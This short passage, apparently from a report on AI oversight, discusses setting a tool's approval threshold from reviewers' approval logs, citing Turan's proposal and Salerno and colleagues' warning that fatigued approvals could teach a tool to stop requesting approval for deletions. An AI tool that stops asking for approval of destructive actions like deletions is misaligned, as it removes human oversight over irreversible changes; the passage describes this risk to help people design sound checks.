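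Setting that threshold from approval logs is risky. Turan suggests that a tool could adjust it by learning which actions reviewers always approve and which they always block, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a real preference. If the employee has approved the last fifty deletions without reading them, a tool that learned from those approvals would treat deletions as safe and stop requesting approval for them.
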